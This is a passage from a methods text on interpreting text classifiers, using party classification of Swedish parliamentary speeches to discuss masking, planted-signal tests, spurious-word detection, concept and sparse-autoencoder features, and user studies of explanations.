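Testing the classifier on new material takes more work, because someone has to collect and label speeches or hold some back from training. A drop in accuracy shows that some of the evidence the classifier uses doesn't apply to the new material, but not which words are responsible. Combining this test with masking can narrow down those words.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier is right on 80 percent of new speeches by members in its training data and on 70 percent of speeches by other members. Masking the common words lowers both figures to 66 percent, a drop of 14 points for the members in the training data but only 4 for the others. This suggests that the classifier had mostly learned personal habits. If accuracy had dropped 14 points for both groups, a habit shared across the party would be more likely.

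The analyst can make the same comparison across time periods by training on speeches up to 2010 and testing on later ones, with and without each group of words. Domain words may well do worse than common words here, since a phrase like "employment tax credit" is useful only while the parties are arguing about it. Words like "we" can also switch from indicating one party to indicating the other, as Hirst and colleagues found when the government changed in Canada.

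Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on product and film reviews. They trained sentiment classifiers on one kind of review and tested them on another, before and after masking words that annotators had judged irrelevant to the sentiment. Masking the words in training improved a classifier trained on kitchen-product reviews from 71.5 to 72.8 percent on film reviews. A classifier trained on film reviews gained 0.3 points on kitchen-product reviews and did slightly worse on electronics reviews. These small effects could mean that the classifiers hardly relied on the masked words, or that they came to rely on other clues that transfer just as badly.

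### Evening out the rates of common words

Masking "also" removes both its presence and its frequency. To test the effect of its frequency alone, the analyst has to make the word equally frequent in both classes and leave the domain words unchanged.

In the Poisson example, deleting each occurrence of the common word in class A with probability 0.2 lowers its average from 10 to 8, the same as in class B. The counts still follow a Poisson distribution, so they no longer carry information about the class. The analyst does this for every common word whose rate differs between the classes, deleting from the class that uses it more, and runs the original classifier on the edited texts. As a control, the analyst deletes the same number of occurrences of common words that both classes use at the same rate.

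These deletions change a speech much less than masking half its words, but they still leave some broken sentences. Retraining on the altered speeches would be risky because the new classifier could learn to recognise the gaps, which fall in different places in the two classes.

The analyst can avoid editing altogether by selecting speeches instead:

1. Train a logistic regression on the counts of the common words alone.
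2. Use it to score every test speech.
3. Pair each Moderate speech with a Social Democrat speech that has nearly the same score, and drop speeches without a match.
4. Run the original classifier on the pairs and compare its accuracy with that on a random sample of the same size.

Within these pairs, a logistic regression can no longer predict the party from the common-word counts. If the classifier's accuracy drops from 78 to 60 percent, it probably relied on those counts. But paired speeches may also be more alike in topic, so the analyst should check whether the domain words still differ between the parties as much as before.

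Deleting a word one occurrence at a time shows whether the classifier responds to the word's rate or only to its presence. If the classifier has learned the rates in the Poisson example, each deletion should move its output towards B by about 0.22 nats. If it responds only to the word's presence, its output should not change until the last occurrence is deleted.

In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) report a related result for presence signals. They trained BERT on FEVER, a dataset for deciding whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They then tested it on two sets of 712 examples in which words that tend to give away the answer appear with both "supports" and "refutes". Accuracy was 85.1 percent on the ordinary test data but 54.0 and 62.4 percent on these sets. Other researchers had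 constructed these examples specially, so some of the drop may have other causes.

### Planting a signal to test the methods

With real speeches, nobody knows which words a perfect explanation would list. Several researchers have therefore planted a clue in the training data, checked that the classifier uses it, and tested whether attribution methods find it.

Zhou and colleagues planted a known signal in some of the most common words in English, the articles. They gave each of 12,000 beer reviews a random label, so the original text could not predict it. They then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A neural network with an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight, reached over 97 percent accuracy. It could only have done this by using the articles, so an accurate explanation would give them nearly all the weight.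 They received 8.6 percent, barely more than their 7.9 percent share of the words. Over 11 training runs on this data, they received an average of 10.3 percent.

In the next test, only the articles in the first half of each review depended on the label. These made up 4.1 percent of the words and received 15.9 percent of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. In one run, the network attended only to these articles, but it did not do so when trained again.

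These results are evidence against attention weights but are weak evidence about LIME or BERT. The network was an LSTM, an older type that combines each word with its neighbours before assigning the weights, so information about an article may already have spread to the words around it. Zhou and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP only on altered photographs of birds. SHAP did best, but it also missed much of the planted evidence. The methods detected the presence of a watermark more often than its absence, which is consistent with their difficulty with absent words.

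Bastings and colleagues tested LIME and gradient methods on BERT. They added made-up tokens to some texts in three datasets and let the tokens determine the label. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In the second, it did so only if another special token was also present, and in the third, the label depended on which of two tokens came first. The altered texts made each dataset 20 percent larger. To confirm that the classifiers had learned how the tokens determined the label, the researchers tested them on texts that all contained the tokens. Accuracy was at least 99.7 percent, compared with 50 percent for classifiers trained on the original data.

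They then measured precision, the share of top-ranked words that were planted tokens. They used the top word for the single-token clue and the top two for the other clues. The table shows the results for BERT on film reviews of about 200 tokens.

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
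| LIME, 100 altered texts | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask tokens as baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

LIME reliably found single tokens given enough altered texts, which is reassuring for domain words like "unemployment insurance", but it often missed one of two tokens that worked together. Integrated Gradients did poorly with the all-zero baseline that its inventors suggest for text. Gradient magnitude did best, but it did much worse on LSTMs, and it has no sign, so it can't show which class a word supports. All the figures come from a single training run of each model.

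Both studies planted signals whose mere presence revealed the label. In the beer reviews, the total number of articles stayed the same, and a single "the" was enough to reveal the label. Du and colleagues also planted such a signal, adding a rare type of quotation mark to 10 percent of the training examples with one label. When they put the mark in every test example, the classifier gave every example that label. None of these experiments shows whether LIME would detect that one party uses "also" 10 times per speech and the other 8 times.

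The designs can be adapted to test whether a classifier depends on how often a common word appears. The analyst gives the speeches random party labels, as in the beer reviews, and deletes every use of a chosen common word. The analyst then reinserts the word at random positions, drawing the number of uses from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10 for one label and 8 for the other. Because every speech goes through the same procedure, broken grammar doesn't reveal the label.

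The check that the classifier has learned the clue must also change, because no classifier could come close to 100 percent accuracy. With one planted word, the best possible rule labels a speech A if it contains the word at least nine times, and this rule is right 63 percent of the time. With ten such words, the best possible accuracy is about 85 percent. A classifier that comes close to 85 percent must be using the words' rates, and the analyst can then see whether LIME ranks the ten planted words above common words that occur at equal rates in both classes. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run like this before analysts apply any attribution method to the model they care about.

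### Frequent words and spurious words

Other studies look for suspicious words in classifiers trained on unaltered data. Du and colleagues ranked the words in two datasets by local mutual information, which measures how strongly a word *w* goes with a label *y*:

LMI(*w*, *y*) = *p*(*w*, *y*) × log[*p*(*y*|*w*)/*p*(*y*)]

The first factor favours frequent words. In the earlier example of 1,000 speeches per class, the common word appears 10,000 and 8,000 times in the two classes, and the rare word 50 and 5 times. The common word scores about 35 times as high for class A as the rare word. As a result, the top 5 percent of the real rankings consisted mostly of function words, negations, numbers and punctuation.

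The researchers then ran Integrated Gradients on every training example. In MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, 25.3 percent of the examples had their highest-scoring word in this top 5 percent, and 66.0 percent had at least one of their three highest-scoring words in it. For FEVER, the figures were 10.8 and 31.4 percent. Du and colleagues conclude that the classifiers rely heavily on such words.

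The percentages alone are weak evidence that the classifiers depend on words such as "only" because, like the stop-word counts in DocXEval, they need to be compared with the words' share of the running text. The researchers also applied the method only to the final part of the network, after BERT had combined each word with its context, so a high score for "only" may partly reflect the rest of the sentence. The drop in accuracy on the special FEVER test sets is better evidence.

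Wang and colleagues wanted to separate spurious words, which happen to go with a label, from genuine ones, which help to determine it. They worked in three steps:

1. Rank the words by their average attention in BERT, with a penalty for rare words.
2. Compare the rankings for two kinds of text, such as film and restaurant reviews. Words that are important in only one of them are suspects.
3. Replace each suspect with synonyms. If this hardly changes the classifier's accuracy, the word is probably genuine, so remove it from the list.

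Three annotators then used sample sentences to judge whether each word determined the sentiment. Among the top 50 words for film reviews, the share that annotators considered spurious rose from 2 percent after the first step to 32 percent after the third. For restaurant reviews, it rose from 18 to 56 percent.

Most of the spurious words the researchers list are content words, such as "burgers", "pancakes" and "patio" for restaurants, and brand names like "Pyrex" for kitchen products. A domain word can therefore be as spurious a clue as a common word.

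The second step can also flag genuine evidence as spurious. Wang and colleagues give the example of "delicious", which is genuine evidence in a restaurant review but looks spurious because film reviews rarely use it. Comparing parliamentary periods would likewise flag words about any policy that the parties debated for only a few years. The annotators' question is also harder to ask about parties, because no single word makes a speech Social Democratic in the way that "terrible" helps to make a review negative.

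*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) instead looks for spurious words by comparing each token's nearest neighbours in the embedding space before and after the model trains on the task. If training moves a neutral word close to words that genuinely indicate a class, such as "Spielberg" next to "great", the model has probably learned to treat the neutral word as evidence. This method should work best for words that are strong clues by themselves. A single use of "also" is nearly worthless as evidence, so the word may barely move even if the classifier relies on how often it appears.

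## Interpreting the list in context and with readers

"The budget bill" was evidence for both Swedish parties, so the word alone doesn't show what the classifier learned from it. Government speakers might defend the bill while opposition speakers attack it, but LIME scores single words and can't show that difference. The analyst has to go back to the speeches to find out.

### Reading rare words in context

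A keyword-in-context search finds every occurrence of a word and prints it with a fixed number of words on either side. Saynova and colleagues use it as the last step of their method, with 20 words on each side. They print two passages for "labour market policy", which ranks second for the Social Democrats by embedding score. In one, the speaker argues that no single measure will solve the problem and lists several, including a good business climate, a new labour market policy and more training. In the other, the speaker wants a good labour market policy for people who need special support to find work, but sees no inherent value in keeping young people out of jobs they could get. The 20-word limit cuts off the second passage before the speaker says what those young people would be doing instead.

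Saynova and colleagues read both passages as calls for more regulation of the labour market, which they consider typical of Social Democrats. That reading is reasonable, but a Moderate could also have asked for a good business climate or objected to keeping employable young people out of work. To judge what is typical, a reader needs to see how Moderates use the same word.

The analyst should therefore draw passages at random from both parties, with at most one or two per member. For "the budget bill", it would also help to sort the passages by the sign of the word's LIME score. If the bill's critics appear mostly where the word points to one party and its defenders where it points to the other, the classifier is probably using the context. The analyst should check this separately for each government, because the party in office tends to defend its own bill.

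Searching for a word and reading the passages that contain it works well for rare words. A word that occurs 30 times in the 2,000 speeches gives 30 passages, or about 1,200 words to read. If "also" occurs eight times per speech, it gives 16,000 passages. Even reading them all would not reveal a frequency signal, because each passage shows one use of the word and the signal is in how many uses there are. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that searching this way is neither feasible nor interesting for very frequent words.

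### Comparing the rates of common words

For a word like "also", the analyst can compare rates instead of passages, starting with the rates within each type of text. In this invented example, the two parties use "also" at the same rate as each other in both prepared speeches and short replies, but Moderates give more of the prepared speeches.

| | Moderates | Social Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| share of words in prepared speeches | 70% | 40% |
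| "also" per 1,000 words, prepared speeches | 10 | 10 |
| "also" per 1,000 words, replies | 6 | 6 |
| "also" per 1,000 words, overall | 8.8 | 7.6 |

The overall rates differ by 1.2 per 1,000 words, which a classifier could use, but the difference comes entirely from the mix of speeches. A reader who saw only the overall rates might wrongly conclude that Moderates have a habit of saying "also".

Next, the analyst compares the rates by member, to rule out the habits of a few frequent speakers, and by parliamentary term. A difference that reverses when the government changes probably reflects the roles of government and opposition, as the difference in the use of "we" did in Canada.

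Counting the words that appear around a common word can also help. If one party's extra uses of "to" are mostly in a phrase like "we want to", the phrase is easier to interpret than the rate of "to".

### Face validity and construct validity

Saynova and colleagues use two ideas from social science to judge their lists. One is face validity, which means that a method appears to measure what it should. The highest-ranked words are largely about taxes and employment, which divide left from right in Swedish politics, so the lists look right. But Saynova and colleagues point out that this judgment depends on implicit decisions, which vary with the researcher and the context.

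Construct validity is the degree to which the results support conclusions about what the researcher wants to measure, here whether a speech is representative of a party. Saynova and colleagues use the keyword passages to assess it. They take it as support for the method's construct validity if a word that the method treats as evidence for the Social Democrats appears in passages that express Social Democratic policy.

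Two passages give little support, because a reader who already knows which party a passage comes from can usually find something in it that fits. Saynova and colleagues provide more examples in an online appendix, but these wouldn't solve the problem unless the reader judged them without knowing the party.

In a better test, political scientists would guess the party behind 100 unlabeled passages, half from each side. They would need at least 61 correct answers to do better than chance at the 5 percent level, and somewhat more if several passages came from the same member. For comparison, they could do the same with passages around randomly chosen political words. If they did equally well on both sets, the classifier's keywords would be no more typical of the parties than other political words.

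Even a good result would only validate the words as a description of the parties, not show that BERT uses the context that the experts used. Because keyword passages don't help readers interpret common words, this kind of validation covers only the listed words that already make sense to them.

### Grouping keywords into concepts

A list of single words also leaves the reader to work out which words belong together. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*, have the classifier group them during training. Their classifiers use attention, with weights that add up to 1 in each text. They first make an ordinary keyword list. For each word *w* and predicted class *c*, they calculate

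score(*w*, *c*) = (total attention to *w* in texts labelled *c*) / (*f*(*w*) + γ)

where *f*(*w*) is the word's frequency in the training texts and γ is a constant, set to 1,000 in one of their experiments. They divide by frequency to reduce noise from stop words and punctuation. The constant keeps very rare words from ranking too high.

Suppose "the" receives total attention of 400 in sports articles and occurs a million times in the corpus, while "quarterback" receives 300 and occurs 3,100 times. "The" scores 0.0004 and "quarterback" 0.073, even though "the" received more attention. So if the classifier had learned to use the frequency of "the" to recognize sports articles, the formula would hide that.

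Looking at the source texts can explain keywords that would be puzzling on a list. In a set of 50,000 news articles in five categories, the keywords for business included "inc", "corp", "boston" and "massachusetts". Shi and colleagues checked the data and found that many of the business articles came from *The Boston Globe*. For film reviews, "8", "7" and "9" were evidence of a positive review because many reviewers give a score out of ten.

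To get concepts, Shi and colleagues replace the attention layer with two layers:

1. Ten attention units each weigh the words of the text in their own way, and each produces a summary. A penalty during training discourages the units from attending to the same words.
2. A second layer weighs the ten summaries and combines them for the classifier. During training, it randomly ignores a few of them so that no single unit takes over.
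3. After training, the average weight of a unit in texts labelled *c* is the concept's score for that class. The words it attends to most, again divided by their frequency, are the concept's keywords.

The table shows seven of the ten concepts. The other three overlap with the first.

| Concept | Business | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| 1: terms such as "economy" and "quarterback" | 0.168 | 0.176 |
| 8: organisations and abbreviations, such as "inc" and "espn" | 0.173 | 0.119 |
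| 9: places | 0.086 | 0.060 |
| 2: roles, such as "economist" and "coach" | 0.054 | 0.100 |
| 5: special characters and stray words | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| 3: punctuation, word fragments and "the" | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| 10: punctuation and stray words | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Shi and colleagues call concepts 5, 3 and 10 meaningless and the least influential. But concept 5 scores slightly higher for business than the concept for roles. In one business article they examine, concept 5 has a weight of 0.103, almost all of it on a single special character, while a concept consisting mainly of "investment" has 0.047. Attention weights are weak evidence of what a model uses, but these concepts are worth testing before dismissing them. Special characters might, for instance, come from a particular newspaper's formatting.

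The method separates some punctuation from subject matter without a stop list. The other concepts may still include common words that their keywords don't show, because keyword scores are divided by word frequency and concept scores are not. A concept could place much of its attention on "the" even if its printed keywords were all rare names.

To check the keywords, Shi and colleagues built a simple classifier from the keywords' scores, using only the five words with the most attention in each text. It agreed with the original model on 84 to 86 percent of texts. Where the two disagreed, the original was wrong 16 to 22 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent where they agreed. Disagreement is therefore useful for spotting doubtful predictions. The agreement rate is weaker evidence that the model relies on the keywords, because accurate classifiers agree on most texts anyway. Like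 Vo and colleagues' test with ten words, this test can't detect a difference in common-word rates.

### Concepts with written labels

Instead of building concepts into the classifier, an analyst can extract them from one that is already trained. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *INTERPRETO*, present a software library for this. One of their examples explains a small relative of BERT that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. It has five steps:

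1. Run 1,000 articles through the classifier and record its internal values at the sixth layer, at the special token that represents the whole text.
2. Divide the articles by predicted class.
3. For each class, find 20 directions such that a mixture of them, with no negative amounts, approximates the values for each article. Each direction is a concept.
4. Measure how strongly the class output responds to a slight change in each concept. Drop the sign and average over the articles to get the concept's importance.
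5. Have a language model, GPT-4.1-nano, write a label for each important concept based on the articles.

The five labels printed for sports include "Consistent references to sports events, players, and results" and "Concise patterns: factual summaries with focus on specific event outcomes". Another class has a concept labeled "Concise reporting style with specific names, events, and dates". The five sports concepts range in importance only from 0.070 to 0.112, so none clearly dominates.

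These labels don't separate subject matter from style. "Concise patterns" could mean that the concept responds to short sentences, to match results, or to both. The language model may also have described something that nearly all news reports share. Because the method extracts concepts separately for each class, every article behind a sports concept has been classified as sports, so "sports" in the label adds little. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that labels depend heavily on the prompt and can be too general or too specific. They add that if a concept makes no sense, the model, the extraction or the label may be at fault, and there is no good way to tell which.

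The analyst can test a label by editing the articles. If rewriting match reports in long sentences with the same facts makes the concept much weaker, the concept responds to style. If replacing the match with a council meeting in equally short sentences makes the concept weaker, it responds to the subject. The analyst can also check how well domain-word counts and common-word rates each predict the concept's strength across articles.

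### Features from sparse autoencoders

Recent work often extracts concepts with sparse autoencoders, which were mentioned earlier for their instability between training runs. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form. The network turns the classifier's internal values **x** into a much longer list of features **h**, then tries to reconstruct **x** from them:

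**h** = σ(*W*₁**x** + *b*₁), **x̂** = *W*₂**h** + *b*₂

Here σ is a function that typically sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and the constants *b* to minimise ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**h**‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. This is meant to give each remaining feature a single meaning. *Position* (2025), which recommends these networks for discovering unknown patterns, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. A mention of unemployment insurance fits that definition better than a slightly higher rate of the word "also" does.

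In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) apply the technique to a BERT classifier with the same four news categories. Their autoencoder has 6,144 features, of which eight can be active for each token. For each feature, they collect the articles in which at least one token activates it and count those articles' predicted and true classes. A user can then rank the features, for example by the share of their articles that the classifier labels as sports, or by the share that it wrongly labels as business.

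Some features are easy to understand. One responds to hostages, another to Nintendo consoles, and a third to the first number in a match score, which depends partly on format. Others have a clear meaning only when strongly active. For example, one feature's strongest activations involve nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones involve international conflict in general.

Like any count of texts, the ranking misses frequency signals, because an article counts the same whether a feature is active for one token or 50. Counting active tokens per 1,000 words would avoid this. Kerrigan and colleagues also caution that their rankings show which features correlate with the predictions, not which ones cause them.

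In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) do test causes, by setting a feature to zero and counting how many labels change. Their method, ClassifSAE, uses one set of internal values per sentence instead of one per token, so a feature could in principle represent a rate. They train the autoencoder together with a small classifier that must reproduce the original model's labels from a subset of the features, which concentrates the relevant features in that subset.

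They report this count over all sentences and over only those where the feature was active. If a feature is active in 2 percent of sentences and removing it changes the label in half of them, the first figure is 1 percent and the second is 50 percent. Reporting both is also a good way to compare rare domain words with common words, since averaging over all texts makes rare evidence look unimportant.

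Across seven language models and four datasets, Le Bail and colleagues report that ClassifSAE's features had clearer meanings than those of other methods and came second in their effect on predictions. But two of their choices favour subject matter. During training, they limit how many texts can activate a feature, because some features were active for a very large share of the data. A feature for common-word rates might well be one of these. They also measure interpretability by how similar in meaning the sentences that activate a feature are. A feature that accurately detected a high rate of "also" would score low if it grouped speeches on fisheries with speeches on taxes. The measure is therefore unsuitable for deciding whether a stylistic feature is real.

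### What readers can do with explanations

Whether readers benefit from any of these explanations is a question for experiments. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, tested nine methods, two of which picked words or phrases at random. They used Amazon reviews, labelled positive or negative, and scientific abstracts from computer science, mathematics and physics. The 367 participants for the reviews were online workers, and the 121 for the abstracts were graduates and postgraduates in relevant subjects. There were three tasks:

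- **Choosing a model.** Participants saw the same text with the top words or phrases of two classifiers highlighted and chose the more reasonable classifier. One was clearly more accurate than the other.
- **Guessing the prediction.** Participants saw only the top three words or phrases and guessed the class.
- **Checking an uncertain prediction.** Participants saw the classifier's probabilities and the evidence for and against its answer, but not the text, and guessed the true class.

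Each task used 100 texts per dataset, and the classifier had misclassified half of them. Confident answers scored 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, while unconfident answers scored 0.5 or −0.5. The table gives average scores, with reviews first and abstracts second.

| Method | Choosing a model | Guessing the prediction | Checking a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| random words | 0.02, −0.11 | 0.06, 0.07 | 0.05, 0.01 |
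| random phrases | 0.02, −0.12 | 0.12, 0.29 | −0.01, 0.02 |
| LIME, words | −0.02, 0.03 | 0.69, 0.70 | 0.02, −0.02 |
| relevance propagation, words | 0.00, −0.03 | 0.13, 0.26 | −0.02, −0.06 |
| relevance propagation, phrases | −0.07, 0.12 | 0.26, 0.44 | 0.08, 0.17 |

LIME was best at helping participants guess the classifier's prediction but hardly helped with the other tasks. It scored 0.64 on both datasets even when the prediction was wrong, so the words it highlighted made the classifier's mistakes look reasonable too. An explanation can therefore be convincing without helping people find a bad model. Participants also tended to prefer whichever classifier had more highlighted text.

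With relevance propagation, phrases of two to four words worked better than single words, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend showing words with their context. Part of the benefit may come from showing more text, because random phrases also made the prediction easier to guess than random words did. Either way, the result supports printing keywords with their surrounding text.

These explanations each covered a single text. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, also tested lists for whole classes, using a classifier that separates genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right about 60 percent of the time on this task and BERT almost 90 percent, a wider gap than on the Swedish speeches. To produce the lists, the researchers had BERT label about 13,700 further reviews and trained a linear model to imitate it. The linear model agreed with BERT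 on 88.2 percent of these reviews, and the list for each class consisted of the model's 20 highest-weighted words.

The 173 participants were divided into groups of about 25. Each participant guessed the classifier's label for a review, then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the experience it described. They did this for 20 training reviews, with explanations for most groups, and ten test reviews without explanations. In both phases, participants could see how the classifier responded to each edit. The results for BERT follow.

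| Explanation during training | Labels guessed correctly (%) | Test labels changed by editing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.1 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 7.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6 | 13.6 |
| words highlighted by the linear model | 60.5 | 21.3 |
| the same highlights and the class lists | 55.7 | 31.6 |

None of the explanations significantly improved participants' guesses. But participants who had seen the class lists changed two and a half times as many test labels as those who had seen no explanation, a significant difference. About a fifth of their edits involved words from the lists. Since the edits changed BERT's output, they are also some evidence that BERT relies on such words.

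Inaccurate explanations cannot fully explain the failure to improve the guesses. Arora and colleagues ran the same experiment on a logistic regression, whose weights explain it exactly, and the accuracy of the guesses rose only from 53.1 to 54.5 percent, which was not significant. Readers have to weigh all the evidence in a text to predict its label, but they may need only a few strong words to change that label. A class list should therefore be more useful for learning how to influence a classifier than for predicting its decisions.

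In a later study, Kerrigan and colleagues had five doctoral students explore the news classifier for 30 minutes each. The students rated the tool as good, averaging 79 out of 100, but several found features they couldn't interpret. They often asked to see whole articles instead of short snippets. Without the full text, they couldn't tell whether the classifier was wrong or the article was mislabeled, and a feature's activation could depend on words outside the snippet. A 20-word window in a parliamentary speech could easily have the same problems.

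None of these studies compared domain words with common words. The closest is Vo and colleagues' experiment with film reviews, in which students were undecided more often when explanations contained more stop words, but the explanation methods also differed in other ways. Arora and colleagues did not divide their class lists by kind of word, although the highlighted evidence for "fake" in one of their example reviews included both "my" and "family".

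A direct test could use four groups of participants. One would get the domain words for each party, another the common words with their typical rates, a third both, and the last neither. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 20 to 30 percent in the share of edits that change the label, each group would need about 290 test edits. If each participant edits ten speeches, that means 29 participants per group, or more because one person's edits are not independent.

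The editing task would favour the domain words, though. In the earlier Poisson example, adding the rare word once shifts the evidence by 2.3 nats, as much as about ten extra uses of the common word. Participants might therefore change more labels with domain words even if the classifier got most of its evidence from common ones. The experiment should also include a task on rates, such as showing participants two versions of a speech, one with four uses of "also" and one with 12, and asking which the classifier would score as more Moderate.
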